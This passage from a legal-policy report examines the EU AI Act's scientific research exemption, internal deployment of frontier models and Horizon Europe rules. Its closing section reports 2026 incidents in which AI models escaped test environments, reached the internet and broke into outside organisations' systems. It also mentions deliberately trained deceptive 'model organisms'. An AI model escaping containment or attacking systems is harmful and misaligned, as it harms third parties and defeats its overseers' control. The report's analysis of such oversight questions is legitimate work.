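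When the company starts selling the system, the university does not become a provider merely because it helped build the system or owns part of the results under the grant agreement. In routine care, the hospital is a deployer if it uses the company's product, but a provider if it uses its own version from the project under its own name.

The university's continued research is the hardest case. The university now uses its copy only to study bias, which is the kind of work the exemption is meant to protect. But the three partners developed the system partly as a product, so on a literal reading it was not "specifically developed" for research. The case resembles the melanoma detector that Meszaros and colleagues consider unclear, except that here the commercial purpose was never dropped. The university would be in a stronger position if it had developed a separate research version from the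 start and kept it out of the exploitation plan.

A public health emergency could speed up this process, because grants under the current work programme allow the funder to request that beneficiaries license their results, on fair and reasonable terms, to organisations that need them to deal with the emergency. In a pandemic, the funder could ask the partners to license a partly tested triage system to other hospitals' suppliers. The grant agreement cannot suspend the AI Act, so whoever released the system would still have a provider's duties.

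### The Living Guidelines on generative AI

The Commission's Directorate-General for Research and Innovation (DG RTD) also publishes guidelines on AI. Its *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) cover how researchers use tools such as chatbots in their work, though people sometimes mistake them for guidance on the AI Act. The Commission developed them with national governments and research bodies in the European Research Area Forum, and they address researchers, research organisations and funders. They are not binding, and legal requirements take precedence over them. Whether a researcher follows them does not affect whether the Act's research exemption applies.

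The guidelines ask researchers to consider whether AI suits a task, take responsibility for what they produce with it, protect confidential material and disclose their use of AI. According to Science|Business' *AI has a place in research, but not in evaluation of Horizon* (2024), the first version, from March 2024, recommended that research organisations train their staff, monitor the use of AI and, where possible, run their own tools. It also advised researchers against substantial use of generative AI in peer review and in evaluating proposals. The European Research Council, which funds individual researchers, took a more relaxed view at the time. Its president, Maria Leptin, said a ban on using AI to write proposals would be "unpoliceable".

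The fourth version of the European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research came out in October 2026. The Commission's *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive update so far. The new version adds advice on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy, and gives funders and reviewers more detailed guidance on using AI to assess proposals and papers.

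Horizon Europe makes some of the same expectations compulsory. Under the European Commission's briefing for evaluators, applicants may use generative AI to write proposals but must disclose which tools they used and how. Evaluators may not delegate the assessment to AI, but they may use it for side tasks, such as collecting background information, if they can keep the proposal confidential.

### Who decides whether a project is exempt

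DG RTD shapes the funding conditions and the Living Guidelines, but the AI Office, part of the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, is responsible for interpreting the AI Act. The AI Office prepares guidance and supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems. The courts ultimately decide what Article 2(6) means.

Ethics clearance from Horizon Europe does not prove that a project is exempt from the AI Act. The experts decide whether the work is ethically acceptable for EU funding, and a national authority that later investigates the triage system does not have to accept their view of the Act. A project officer's informal assurance that "this is only research" would carry even less weight. The authority could, however, use the funding application as evidence of what the partners intended.

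The Commission has proposed a successor to Horizon Europe for 2028 to 2034, so the conditions for new grants may change after 2027. Neither that programme nor the Commission's strategy for AI in science, which is a policy document, can amend Article 2(6). Horizon Europe contracts will last well into the next programme. If a four-year project starts in early 2028 with money from a 2027 call, its participants could have to keep trying to exploit the results until 2036.

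## Whether the exemption leaves gaps in safety oversight

Horizon Europe's ethics experts review only the projects that apply for its funding. A company that funds its own research signs no grant agreement, so if its AI is also outside the AI Act, there may be no EU-level check on that AI until something goes wrong. Critics worry that companies will pass off commercial work as science, and that a company's most capable AI could do harm before release, while only its staff are using it.

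### Commercial work under a research label

Regulatory arbitrage means using a gap or ambiguity in the law to avoid stricter rules. Liane Colonna, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, applied the idea to the draft AI Act in 2023. According to the abstract in Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), she argues that research is moving from single disciplines to projects that combine several disciplines and many public and private organisations. In her view, the draft ignored this change, and both public and private bodies could use the research exemption to avoid the Act's duties.

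Meszaros and colleagues make a similar argument about the final text, and add that much of the mixing is honest. Many researchers cannot tell whether their work is driven purely by curiosity or will have applications, and people at an early stage often misjudge what a project could be worth. A test based on purpose is therefore hard for honest researchers to apply, and less honest ones can exploit the uncertainty.

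The main reply to concerns about gaps is that "sole purpose" is a strict condition, and that the final Act dropped the Council's broader exclusion, which was still under negotiation when Colonna presented her paper. A company cannot sell a product under the exemption, so falsely labelling it as research has little commercial benefit. A false label could be more useful for unsold AI that still affects people, such as a system an organisation uses for real decisions while calling the work a study.

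The condition is strictly worded, but Article 2(6) does not require anyone to notify an authority before relying on the exemption. An authority would have to learn that a system exists before it could judge the system's purpose.

Other laws fill part of the gap. Meszaros and colleagues point out that attempts to evade the Act could also break the GDPR, and many projects need approval from an ethics committee. But the GDPR applies only to personal data, and ethics review often depends on the funder or the field. Meszaros and colleagues also argue that evasion is unlikely to succeed because the Act applies to AI that affects people in the EU, wherever the provider is. This is a good answer to disguised real-world testing, the problem they were addressing, but it helps less with Article 2(6), which excludes research AI and its output from the Act altogether.

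Nothing in the Act suggests that a model loses its exemption retroactively if it later proves commercially valuable. The more natural reading is that a provider's duties begin with the commercial release and that the earlier research remains lawful. This is reasonable for a team that changed its plans, but it also means that a team that always intended to sell has little to lose by claiming the exemption first.

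The scenarios in the paper by Meszaros and colleagues are hypothetical. The duties for high-risk systems, which would give companies the strongest reason to cheat, do not apply yet, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence either way.

### AI that a company uses before releasing it

Internal deployment means that a developer uses its own AI inside the organisation without releasing it. Pistillo gives the example of GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. He also cites METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, which reported in May 2026 that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. The use he discusses most is having AI help to design and train its successors. Researchers fear that this could speed up AI progress until people can no longer understand or control the result.

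California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. The AI Act has no such provision, so Pistillo has to base his argument on the Act's definitions.

Suppose an American company with an office in Dublin trains a new general-purpose model, builds a coding assistant around it, and gives the assistant to its engineers to help develop the company's next product. Pistillo argues that the pre-market exclusion applies while the company trains the model and builds the assistant, but ends when the Dublin engineers start using the assistant in their work, because "putting into service" includes supply for the provider's own use in the EU. He takes "supply" to mean making a system available, and notes that the Act's definition of an AI system does not depend on who uses it. Even if only the company's engineers in California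 have the assistant, the Act might still apply when colleagues in Dublin use its output.

Bringing the assistant under the Act would change little by itself, since coding tools are not normally high-risk. The rules for the model inside it matter more, because if that model poses systemic risk, its provider has to assess and reduce the risk. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

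The duties for general-purpose models start when a model is placed on the market, and the company has released nothing. Pistillo responds by citing recital 97, which states that a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Companies nearly always build a model into a system before using it internally, because a bare model cannot run code or search files, so few internal models would fall outside these duties.

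Article 2(6) is then the company's last defence, but it does not apply because the company did not develop the assistant solely for scientific research and the engineers are using it to make a product.

### The case against Pistillo's reading

The Act's main provision on scope, Article 2(1), covers anyone who puts an AI system into service, but it mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. Read literally, it does not cover a model used internally until that model is released. Pistillo relies on recital 97 to avoid that result, although he rejects recital 109 because recitals cannot override articles. He can answer that recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means, while recital 109 would contradict Article 2(6). That distinction is defensible but weak, since few people would describe an in-house tool as being on the market.

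His second argument depends less on the recital. If internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them were outside the Act, it would still apply to internal systems that use weaker, specialised models. The most capable AI would then escape rules that less capable AI had to follow. This is a good reason to amend an unclear law, but a court might hesitate to read a missing phrase into Article 2(1) because of it.

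Recital 97 also favours the companies by stating that the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, concludes that the Act generally does not apply to models used only internally if both conditions hold. Another law firm, Freshfields, reports that the Commission's guidelines list use for internal processes as an example of placing a general-purpose model on the market. The two accounts are compatible if the Commission means internal uses that fail one of the conditions.

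The dispute over the coding assistant would then be about the word "essential". A company whose engineers use the assistant for convenience can say that it would ship the same product without it, but a company that has handed most of its development work to the assistant cannot easily say so. On this reading, the Act would apply to internal AI roughly when the company comes to depend on it. That is a sensible result, but an outsider would find it very hard to tell when a company has reached that point.

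The first internal use can also be hard to identify. Pistillo quotes Anthropic as saying that, late in training, it gave staff several unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation". Evaluation sounds like the testing that Article 2(8) excludes, but internal use sounds like putting into service. Pistillo accepts that it is unclear which activities the exclusion covers.

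*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also concludes that the Act may apply to models that a company never releases. No court has confirmed either reading.

### What chemicals law suggests about "scientific" research

If the Act covers internal AI, companies will have a reason to describe more of their work as scientific research. Pistillo uses REACH, a chemicals law, to separate scientific from product-oriented work.

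Under REACH, scientific research and development means experiments, analysis or research under controlled conditions, with less than one tonne of a substance a year. According to guidance from the European Chemicals Agency, conditions are controlled if measures limit the exposure of people and the environment to the substance. REACH defines product and process-oriented research as scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance, which can take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production.

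Pistillo identifies AI research that is scientific in both scale and purpose. Interpretability researchers try to work out what computations a model performs. OpenAI, for example, trained models with a design similar to GPT-2 and forced most of their internal connections to zero, which made the computations easier to separate. Other researchers train a model to have a known fault, such as a hidden objective, to see whether safety methods can find or remove it. They call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study. Pistillo also mentions a model that Google DeepMind built with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies.

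His examples of product-oriented work are training methods that fix weaknesses in a company's current systems and more efficient ways to use its chips. Such work can be scientifically original, but its direct aim is to improve a product or how it is made.

Pistillo raises the main objections himself. Some pure science is done on a very large scale. The paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider had about 3,000 authors, and that work was not product development. The GDPR's description of scientific research does not mention scale either. But purpose alone does not clearly separate research from product development, because basic findings feed later products. If an AI system produces a new way for models to learn, its developer may publish the idea as science and then build the next commercial model on it.

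REACH is also only loosely comparable because it exempts scientific research from only some of its rules, whereas the exemption in Article 2(6) covers the whole AI Act. REACH's requirement that research take place under controlled conditions may be the most useful part of the comparison. Pistillo suggests that this requirement helps explain why chemicals law regulates laboratory science lightly, since an accident there should stay small. Article 2(6) has no such requirement, so an AI system's exemption depends on its purpose rather than on how well its developers contain it.

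That omission has benefits as well as risks. Researchers who train a deceptive model so they can learn to detect deception need a law that does not treat their model like a product. A narrower exemption could burden some of the work that regulators rely on to understand dangerous AI.

### The separate rules for general-purpose models

Besides the scientific research exemption and the pre-market exclusion, the Act has research carve-outs specific to general-purpose models, in one article and two recitals.

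| Provision | What it leaves out | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(63) | Models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market | Ends at placing on the market |
| Recital 97, on research | The same models | Research, development and prototyping must be the sole purpose |
| Recital 97, on internal processes | A provider's own model in purely internal use | Must not be essential to a product or service for others, or affect people's rights |
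| Recital 109 | People who "develop or use" models for scientific research | Conflicts with Article 2(6) |

Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose AI models, excludes models still in research, development or prototyping, and the research does not have to be scientific. A commercial lab with a powerful unreleased model would therefore do better to rely on this exclusion than on the scientific research exemption in Article 2(6). The exclusion ends once the model is placed on the market, and recital 97 addresses when internal use counts as doing so.

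The conflict between recital 109 and Article 2(6) matters when a model's development and use have different purposes. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model for commercial products but then uses it only to study protein folding. The recital seems to free the company from a provider's duties, but Article 2(6) does not, and Pistillo thinks the article prevails. Recital 109 can still matter where an article is ambiguous. For instance, it might support exempting the melanoma detector whose developers turned it into a research tool midway.

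### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

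OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and now runs its frontier training without live internet access.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it sent its first information requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, monitoring and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks on outside organisations.

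In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December it was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission said publicly only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

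No official appears to have applied Article 2(6) to any of these incidents, or to OpenAI's pause. Some news reports mention a "research exemption", but the legal argument has been about testing before release, which Article 2(8) covers. The incidents therefore illustrate the problem but do not show how anyone will interpret the scientific research exemption.

The fullest account of the Commission's position comes from an unnamed official in the Euronews report, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The official said that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He says the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, and calls it "a bit of a stretch"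 to say that an escaped agent has been put into service.

Scannell's reading of those words is more convincing, because nobody supplied these agents to Hugging Face for their intended purpose. The rule on real-world testing does not obviously support the Commission's position either, because an accidental escape is not a test of the system for its intended purpose.

The Commission has a stronger argument about the companies' conduct before the escape. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risk "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If a model reaches the market, that would let the AI Office ask how the provider contained it during training. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is harder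 to make about a model the developer never intends to release, unless internal use already counts as placing it on the market. Pistillo's analysis would matter most for such a model.

Article 2(6) would probably not exempt most of the models involved, because testing a future product's hacking ability is part of developing that product. The case is less clear for a research model used only inside the company, and would depend on what the company built it to do and what else its staff used it for. If scientific research was the model's only purpose, the exemption would, on a literal reading, still apply after the model had escaped, since the article does not require containment.

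Other laws would still apply to such an escape, but mostly after the damage is done. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that it violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for defective products. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that manufacturers can argue under the directive that a product left their control against their will. He asks whether that argument should be enough for AI, or whether someone should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.
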